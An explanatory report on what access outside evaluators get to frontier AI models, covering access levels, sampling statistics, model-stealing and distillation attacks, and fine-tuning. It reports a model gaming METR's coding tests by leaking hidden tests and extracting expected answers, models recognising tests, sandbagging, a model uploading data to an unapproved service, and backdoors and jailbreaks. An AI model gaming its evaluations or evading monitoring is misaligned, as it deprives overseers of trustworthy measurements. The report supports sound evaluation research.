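# Model access for third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI: what each method needs and why developers resist sharing base weights

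## What outside evaluators check and what access they can be given

Third-party safety evaluation is the testing of AI models by organisations other than the companies that build them. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies develop them. Some evaluators are private organisations: METR measures how much work a model can carry out on its own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests what a model could contribute to biological harm. Others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers also test their models, with more staff and fuller access, but governments, customers and insurers have reason to want an independent assessment.

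The access a developer grants limits what an evaluator can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a survey whose many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, found at the start of 2026 that most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. The few with the most access had an early test interface, some internal documents, the model's written reasoning and versions of the model that do not refuse requests. They depended on the developers' goodwill for that access, and sometimes for money.

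By the autumn of 2026, access had changed at two companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. It concluded that outsiders should see the material and publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

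### How a developer builds a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the numbers to make the network better at predicting the next token, the unit in which a language model processes text. A short word is usually one token, while "computation" might split into "com", "put" and "ation", an example from Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023).

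Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some outputs over others. At this stage the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, though it may still be able to do what it refuses to do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that training on internet text can teach a model how to do illegal or harmful things, and that developers then try to remove these abilities by fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). The abilities can come back through jailbreaks (prompts that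 get round the refusals) or through more fine-tuning on a small number of new examples.

The public never uses the model on its own. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), tools such as web search, and classifiers, which are separate filters that block some inputs and outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the defence think tank RUSI, calls the trained network the model and the whole assembly the system. One model can be used in many systems with different risks.

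If a model fails a task while a developer's classifiers are running, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model or the classifiers were responsible. In *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 thread on the forum LessWrong, a participant wrote that Apollo Research had no access to Anthropic's Claude Fable without its strict classifiers on AI research and development. According to the same thread, OpenAI had given METR a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol.

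### The numbers inside the model

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

A gradient describes how a measured quantity would change if the numbers it depends on changed slightly. In training, that quantity is the loss, a measure of error, and the gradient has one entry for each weight. The developer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times. An evaluator can also take a gradient with respect to the input to find which change to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer.

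The network outputs a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, are the log-probabilities. The system then picks a token, with its settings controlling how random the choice is, and repeats the process for the next one.

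Log-probabilities help evaluators detect rare outputs. Suppose a model begins its reply to some request with a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With access to log-probabilities, the evaluator can add up the values for the sentence's tokens to get its probability, but only for a sentence they thought to check.

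### What the evaluator has to verify

The simplest claims to state are about dangerous capabilities, for instance that a model cannot give serious help to someone building a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. One success in testing shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the prompts were poor, the model refused or the time ran out. Evaluators therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make it refuse. Related studies measure uplift, which is how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task.

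Claims about a model's tendency to misbehave concern whether it deceives its users, sabotages work or games its own scoring when nobody has asked it to do anything bad. Evaluators need to know how often this happens in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outputs alone are becoming weak evidence of this, because recent models can often tell a test from deployment and may behave better in the test.

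To test the strength of safeguards, an evaluator needs the filters switched on, whereas a capability test needs them off. It also helps to examine the filters separately from the model, which Casper and colleagues note is impossible for an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs. Brundage and colleagues observe that some defences work across a whole platform, for example by detecting a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces over several accounts. An evaluator with special access would not be testing those defences under real conditions.

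A claim that a model has no hidden behaviour is harder to check than any of these. The standard example is a backdoor, a response that someone has trained the model to give only after a secret trigger. The claim covers every possible input, and Casper and colleagues stress that no finite number of queries can guarantee it without further assumptions.

Finally, a developer may make claims about how it trained the model, such as that it excluded certain topics from the data or did not train on the test questions. Testing the finished model is a poor way to check these claims because they concern past events. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had such training. This undermined the explanation, though the observations still held.

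A single engagement can mix several of these. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI studying subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. The team plans to ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. To answer the questions about training and internal use, the team needs records and logs, respectively, which an interface to the finished model doesn't provide.

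Many claims are also too vague to verify, however much access an evaluator has. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe only loosely how well their safeguards work.

### Two ways of dividing up access

Bucknall and Trager sorted access into five categories by what the researcher does: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and a category they call "meta". Sampling means sending prompts and reading replies, perhaps with logits and control over how the model selects tokens. "Meta" covers training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and facts about how the developer built the model.

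They coded 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to see which of these types of access are used in practice. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models, 5 relied entirely on a developer's interface. None of the 25 papers that tried to explain a model's inner workings did so; their researchers used either their own organisation's models or models with public weights. The interviewees thought that plain sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, but several doubted that this would last. The papers date from 2020 to early 2023, so the counts reflect researchers' habits under the access available then more than what evaluators need now.

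Casper and colleagues, three of whom worked at Apollo Research, classified access using terms from software testing, in which a darker box means the tester can see less. Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers all weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues added two categories to these. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. De facto white-box access lets an evaluator run any computation on the model through an interface but not copy its parameters.

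De facto white-box access is the most useful category in the scheme. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access permits, and de facto white-box access is enough for every test they list, including gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal states, analysis of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning. Only copying the parameters, which is not a test, requires full white-box access.

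### Adding information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, kept the categories of black-, grey- and white-box access as one of three dimensions. The other two are what the evaluator learns about the model and how long the evaluation lasts. They combined the three into access levels and matched these to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

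Access Level 1 (AL1) is broader than its label, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. The evaluator can query the model before release, along with checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) and helpful-only variants. The evaluator can also read the raw chain of thought (the model's full written reasoning) and have the classifiers switched off. The developer supplies the system prompt, a description of the safeguards and an outline of which topics the training data included or left out. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, the classifiers' responses and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choosing, direct access to the classifiers, a detailed breakdown of the training data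 and the complete internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues call for at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

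More access on one dimension only partly makes up for less on another. Log-probabilities save some time by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs. But a backdoor may remain very hard to find by querying, even for someone who has the whole training dataset, and a team with five days can make little use of a large file of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 to be clearly feasible for the companies. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

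### The labels conflict

These works do not use the colour labels in the same way. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as white-box, Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues list it as outside-the-box in their access table. Hurel and colleagues adopted the levels AL1 to AL3 but moved the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2.

| Operation | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
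| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the raw chain of thought | not placed | black-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Query a helpful-only model | not placed | black-box | outside-the-box | not placed |
| Read token probabilities or logits | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Fine-tune on one's own data | white-box | grey-box | outside-the-box | grey-box |
| Read the weights | white-box | not listed | white-box | white-box |
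| Examine the full training data | outside-the-box | counted as information | outside-the-box | white-box |

Even a single work can define types of access inconsistently. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes training data in white-box access, but their access table excludes it. Another of their lists groups fine-tuning, helpful-only models and weights under "system access". Charnock and colleagues describe a partial view of activations as grey-box, but their access levels don't include activations until AL3.

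Fine-tuning is the hardest method to place on a single scale from black-box to white-box access, because the evaluator can change the model's weights without seeing them. The evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's machines adjust the weights, and the evaluator can then query the new model. This is deep access in terms of what the evaluator can change, but hardly deeper than prompting in terms of what they can see. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warned in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that talk of a "spectrum" wrongly suggests that usefulness rises steadily with access.

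The confusion causes practical problems. Apollo Research's call for "white-box access" covers the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, models with reduced safeguards, activations, and interfaces through which an evaluator can suppress a model's internal signs of being in a test. On the scale of Charnock and colleagues, two of those items are black-box and one is grey-box. A developer could grant those three and truthfully say that it had refused white-box access. It is clearer to name the operations, as in "the evaluator could fine-tune on its own data and read log-probabilities."

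### Reading, changing and holding the weights

Three quite different permissions tend to hide behind the phrase "access to the weights".

An evaluator who can read a model's internals can see its weights, activations or gradients, or run computations on them. An evaluator who can change internals can make temporary changes, such as setting some activations to zero during one run to see what the model does without them, or lasting changes through fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager show that a developer can grant either permission without the other. A researcher can switch off part of a network and observe the effect without knowing the values it held. A researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, without seeing the activations.

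An evaluator who holds the weights has a copy of the file and can read or change anything in it without further permission. The developer can no longer limit, log or end that use. Every technique Casper and colleagues list can be run without giving the evaluator a copy, so the case for deep testing does not by itself justify handing over the file.

One advantage of having a copy of the model is that the evaluator knows exactly what it is testing. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators working through interfaces have faced severe rate limits, model updates in the middle of a test, and providers that switched to a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone. None of this can happen when evaluators run a copy on their own machines. An evaluator without a copy has to trust the developer to run the right model, or find a technical way to check.

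Letting an evaluator read a model's internals can come close to handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would be fairly harmless, but that the products of weights and activations might let a recipient reconstruct the parameters. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. Casper and colleagues therefore consider a rule against sharing weights neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. When they wrote, designing an interface flexible enough for auditors and still safe was an open research problem.

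### Two meanings of "base weights"

The word "base" is also ambiguous. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents, describes a company that builds a product on someone else's model as having prompts and logs but lacking "the base model's weights". There, "base model" means the model the product is built on, including its post-training. Bucknall and Trager use "base" for the pretrained model that fine-tuning starts from, which is the more common usage among researchers.

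An evaluator needs the finished weights to check the model that the public uses. To find out what post-training changed, or whether it removed an ability or only hid it, the evaluator also needs the pretrained model for comparison. A helpful-only model can't replace the pretrained model, because it has normally been trained to follow instructions and lacks only the training to refuse.

Here "base model" means the pretrained model. "Base-weight access" means the ability to compute directly on the parameters of the base model, or of versions trained from it, whether or not the evaluator holds a copy. Querying a base model does not count. A developer could put the pretrained checkpoint behind an ordinary interface, which Charnock and colleagues would class as black-box access at AL1. The evaluator could then learn how the model behaved before its safety training without having access to the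 weights.

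## What can be verified by querying the model

Inference access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Developers grant it at several levels, and each higher level usually lets an evaluator rule out an explanation that they couldn't rule out with less access.

### From the public product to a model that does not refuse

Anyone can test the public product. If it gives usable instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen, users can get those instructions, and deeper access would add little to the finding. If it refuses, the evaluator learns how the product responds but almost nothing about whether the model contains the information. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits can also keep the sample too small to support a statistical conclusion. Because the model is already public, a bad result comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

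Giving testers a checkpoint before release solves the timing problem, but if the developer keeps training the model, the findings describe a version that nobody will use. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared the practices of eight developers in 2025 and reported that OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints of GPT-5 and the final launch candidates. Testers with both can repeat their work on the final version and see which results still hold.

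With a helpful-only version, the evaluator can separate what a model cannot do from what it declines to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on such a model before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. A low score from that panel suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, whereas a low score for the public product might reflect only refusals. OpenAI makes helpful-only models by post-training, so their abilities may differ slightly from those of the public model.

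Switching off the filters shows how much of the protection comes from the model's own refusals. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to three versions. The helpful-only model without filters answers 900, the ordinary model without filters answers 60, and the public product answers 2. The model can therefore answer at least 900, refusal training stops about 840, and the filters stop about 58 of the remaining 60. An evaluator who tested only the public product would see the 2 answers but couldn't separate the effects of refusal training and filters. A fourth run, on the helpful-only model with the filters on, would let the evaluator estimate how much the filters catch once an attacker gets past the refusals, which is probably the most useful number for judging safety against a determined attacker.

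Developers gave outside testers different levels of access. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind's testers got Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters disabled, but no helpful-only version. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported granting "helpful-only" or base-model access. The comparison combines these two kinds of access in one category, so it doesn't show whether any outsider queried a base model. It lists no such access for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and much of its other information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

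### Reading the model's reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the largest developers show the public only a summary. An evaluator with the raw chain of thought can see why a test produced the result it did. A model that fails a laboratory-planning task may lack the knowledge, or it may have misread the question, hit a broken tool, or deliberately done badly. The final answer can look the same in all four cases. OpenAI says it grants evaluators this access because some sandbagging and scheming might be visible only in the reasoning.

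If a model's chain of thought contains a plan to deceive the tester, that is strong evidence of bad intentions. The absence of anything suspicious is much weaker evidence of good ones, because the model may have acted for reasons it did not write down. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since penalising bad intentions that appear there might teach the model to leave them out of the text without giving them up. An evaluator who reads only the reasoning has to take the developer's word that no such training took place.

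A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. This could mean that Sol recognized tests less often, or that it recognized them just as often but wrote this down less.

### What a run of clean answers rules out

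Suppose an evaluator sends *n* queries and sees no failure. Let *p* be the probability that any one use of the model produces the failure. If the queries are independent, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

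A clean run of 3,000 answers is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish those cases. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would require three million clean answers. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1 in 630.

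According to Transformer, OpenAI found that in about 0.25 per cent of real coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. At that rate, an outsider who ran 100 similar tasks would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such behaviour. They would need to run about 1,200 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

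Some failures are so rare that they appear only after many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) repeatedly sampled replies to 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without using jailbreaks. Models that looked safe at first eventually gave harmful answers to significantly more of the requests, and for some requests a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. A benchmark that asks each question once would almost certainly record refusals for those requests.

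This arithmetic assumes that each query is an independent draw from the same uses that the safety claim covers. Evaluators break this assumption when they reuse prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 1 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator who sends 3,000 different prompts, chosen at random, will almost certainly see failures. One who chooses 30 prompts at random and samples each 100 times also gets 3,000 answers, but has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The effective sample size is closer to 30, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10 per cent.

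A backdoor is an extreme version of the same problem, because every query without the trigger will come back clean, however many the evaluator runs. The 3/*n* bound may then hold for the evaluator's prompts but not for a user who knows the trigger and gets the bad behaviour every time. Accidental triggers can have a similar effect. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that rare inputs can become much more common when the conditions of use change, especially when an attacker chooses the inputs.

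The assumption also fails if the model can recognise a test, because its answers then all depend on that recognition. More queries give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under testing, but they don't make the estimate a better guide to how it behaves in deployment.

### Measuring rare outputs without sampling them

An evaluator can measure the probability of a sentence that sampling would almost never produce by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the log-probabilities for a twelve-token sentence that would open a dangerous reply add up to −13.8, its probability is *e* to the power of −13.8, or about one in a million. This takes one pass through the model, whereas the evaluator would have to sample about three million replies to have a good chance of seeing the sentence once.

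This changes the kind of conclusion available. "We did not see it" becomes "on this prompt, its probability is one in a million."

The method gives the probability of one wording, and a model could express the same dangerous content in a huge number of ways, so the result is only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour. With reasoning models, the probability of an answer also depends on the reasoning that comes before it. A score taken after one chain of thought applies only to that chain, so the evaluator has to average over many. The evaluator also needs an interface that can score supplied text. Many interfaces return only the few most likely tokens at each step of the model's own reply, and a one-in-a-million sentence will usually contain tokens that are not among them.

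Researchers are working on ways around the first limit. *Estimating Tail Risks* proposes a way to estimate the total probability of any harmful reply to a given prompt, using far fewer samples than plain repetition would need. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs* studies failures that are rare because few prompts cause them. One of its methods is importance sampling, in which the researcher draws inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then reduces the weight of each one in proportion to how much the procedure over-represented it. The experiments used small models and random strings of tokens whose distribution the researchers had defined exactly, but nobody has an exact distribution for what millions of users will type.

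*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability, a difference easily lost in reports of red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. A jailbreak proves that a failure exists, but how often it will happen depends on how many people will find the jailbreak, which can't be determined from any quantity of log-probabilities.

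### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with most of the access described above. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (METR's term for a helpful-only model), and an interface that returned the model's raw chain of thought. It also provided a setup guide for its coding agent, Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR does not list log-probabilities among the access it received.

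METR wanted to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and METR calculates the horizon from how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

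| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had kept trying. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

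METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be sound, but it rests much more on the developer's own results and on extrapolation than on METR's queries.

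Deeper access to the model might not have narrowed the range. METR had trouble deciding what should count as a success, and examining the weights would not settle that. METR suggests that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could repair the exploitable environments, reword the instructions and run the tasks again. In principle, this requires only inference access and staff time.

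METR was somewhat reassured about the model's alignment because the misbehaviour was overt, and because OpenAI had detected it and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR reasoned that more serious tendencies would probably have shown up too. But if a future model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

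OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says both sides informally understood that the review covered confidential information and intellectual property, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

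The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how such a right can work. They require an assessor to get written approval before publishing, and they class the outputs of non-public models as confidential. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version by the date of publication. An evaluator's results on the public model therefore become easier to publish after launch, but results on a helpful-only version don't, because OpenAI has no plan to release it. The developer thus keeps control longest over results from the version that reveals most about dangerous capabilities.

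### What output scores reveal about a model's size

One of developers' two technical worries about inference access is that outputs can leak facts about the model itself. In the best-known demonstration, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several commercial models from their output scores.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden width, into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while typical open models of the time had widths of a few thousand. Because the scores are all computed from the same *h* numbers, they can vary in at most *h* independent ways.

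For example, suppose a model has three tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden width of 2. Its last layer receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives the three tokens the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Three prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, 2, 7). An outsider who sees only these scores can work out that the third list is 2.5 times the first minus one eighth of the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because all of them lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Since two lists are enough to produce all the others, the hidden width is 2.

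Carlini and colleagues did the same with Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of independent directions in the scores rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, then stopped rising.

Commercial interfaces did not return every score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias and the reference token's log-probability from each token's log-probability, which gave them the original scores up to a constant. They repeated this across the vocabulary to recover the full list of scores.

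"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, up to a mathematical transformation that the researchers couldn't undo. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the figure and asked them not to publish it. Google and OpenAI then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers had proposed, a ban on requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, would make the attack about ten times more expensive.

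This is a fairly weak reason to refuse log-probabilities to an evaluator under contract. The attack recovers one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. Their attacks on commercial interfaces also relied on the bias, which an evaluator doesn't need to score a chosen sentence. A developer could leave the bias out and return scores only for the tokens in the evaluator's own text. OpenAI's interface once offered log-probabilities for users' own text, but the company removed that option in 2023, so outside evaluators lost the simplest way to score a rare sentence.

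### Distillation and the evaluator's queries

The other worry, which has become much more serious since, is distillation. A competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them, without recovering any weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, calls distillation "adversarial" when it is systematic and unauthorised. Anthropic and OpenAI both object to this on safety as well as commercial grounds, since a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

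The full reasoning is more useful to a copier than the answers alone. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, details an experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, giving one copy summaries of the reasoning and the other the full text. After some reinforcement learning, the full-text student scored 36.0 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, against 26.2 for the summary student. On a second security test, the full-text student scored 38.4 against 30.6.

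Those results are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens. With a budget of about 16,000, the order reversed on ExploitBench, where the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent and the other student 13.6 per cent, so the advantage depends on the reasoning budget. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, 许 describes a similar advantage in a result from Anthropic. A student scored 80.4 per cent on a programming benchmark after training on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8 per cent after training on summaries.

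OpenAI thinks that full reasoning from permitted work can also transfer skills beyond that work if enough of it gets out. An evaluator's stored transcripts are a record of such reasoning, and raw chain of thought is among the most useful things an evaluator can have at this level of access.

Until recently, though, withholding a model's reasoning from evaluators gave limited protection, because attackers could often extract it through public access. In OpenAI's tests, attacks designed to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The models differed as well as the defences, so the defences may not account for the whole drop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers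 by around 90 to 99 per cent. As developers make extraction through public access harder, the transcripts held by evaluators become a larger share of what could still leak, which strengthens the case for making evaluators store them securely.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on distillation described Chinese developers extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests. These attributions come from US companies and the US government. When OpenAI linked part of a campaign that summer to people associated with Moonshot AI, CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

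The table compares the volumes the companies reported with the number of clean answers an evaluator needs under the 3/*n* bound. The Gemini figure is Google's, as reported in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

| Activity | Exchanges or queries |
| --- | --- |
| Clean test for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| One campaign against Gemini | over 100,000 |
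| DeepSeek's campaign against Claude | over 150,000 |
| Clean test for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Moonshot AI's campaign against Claude | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's campaign against Claude | over 13 million |

An ordinary question-and-answer evaluation takes few queries by comparison. Tests of agents take more, because one task can involve many calls to the model. Running 100 tasks ten times each, at 100 calls per run, would take 100,000 calls, about the size of the Gemini campaign. Ruling out one-in-a-million failures by sampling would take about as many queries as Moonshot allegedly made. Access to log-probabilities would reduce that number considerably, which might persuade developers worried about distillation to grant it.

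A developer therefore can't distinguish an evaluator from a copier by the volume or pattern of queries alone. Anthropic says distillation is marked by massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content that would be valuable for training. A large evaluation of coding ability could have all three. The difference is that the developer knows who the evaluator is, can cap its queries and can sue it. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and xAI cap evaluators' queries, at higher limits than ordinary customers get, while Z.ai reported no caps.

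However, the developer often can't check the contents of the queries. Several companies offer not to record evaluators' inputs or outputs. This stops the test questions from leaking into future training, but it also prevents the developer from checking the traffic later for signs of copying.

The new defences can interfere with outside testing too. OpenAI's latest models discard their earlier reasoning if a user edits the conversation history, for instance by shortening a tool's output. According to 日本時事新聞, this can raise costs and lower the quality of answers. Software that evaluators use to run long tasks often edits the history this way, so a test that worked on an older model may understate a newer model's abilities. Since November 2026, OpenAI's terms have also forbidden attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't intend to train a model, so researchers without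 an agreement can't extract the raw chain of thought without breaking those terms.

In the US advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. An evaluator with an agreement can ask the developer to exempt its account from this. An independent researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts to the public product may get worse answers than other users and would have no way of knowing.

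## What fine-tuning access adds

An evaluator who can only query a model has to find a prompt that brings out an ability. With fine-tuning access, the evaluator can train the model a little further and see whether the ability appears. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that nobody can search all possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The model may therefore be able to give a worse answer than any the evaluator finds by prompting.

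Fine-tuning helps because suppressing an ability is easier than removing it. Developers use refusal training, and sometimes unlearning, which is training meant to erase a model's knowledge of a chosen subject. Both adjust the weights until the unwanted answers stop appearing. The network may have lost the information, or it may still hold it but no longer use it in the situations that came up during training. If the information is still there, a small further change to the weights can make it usable again.

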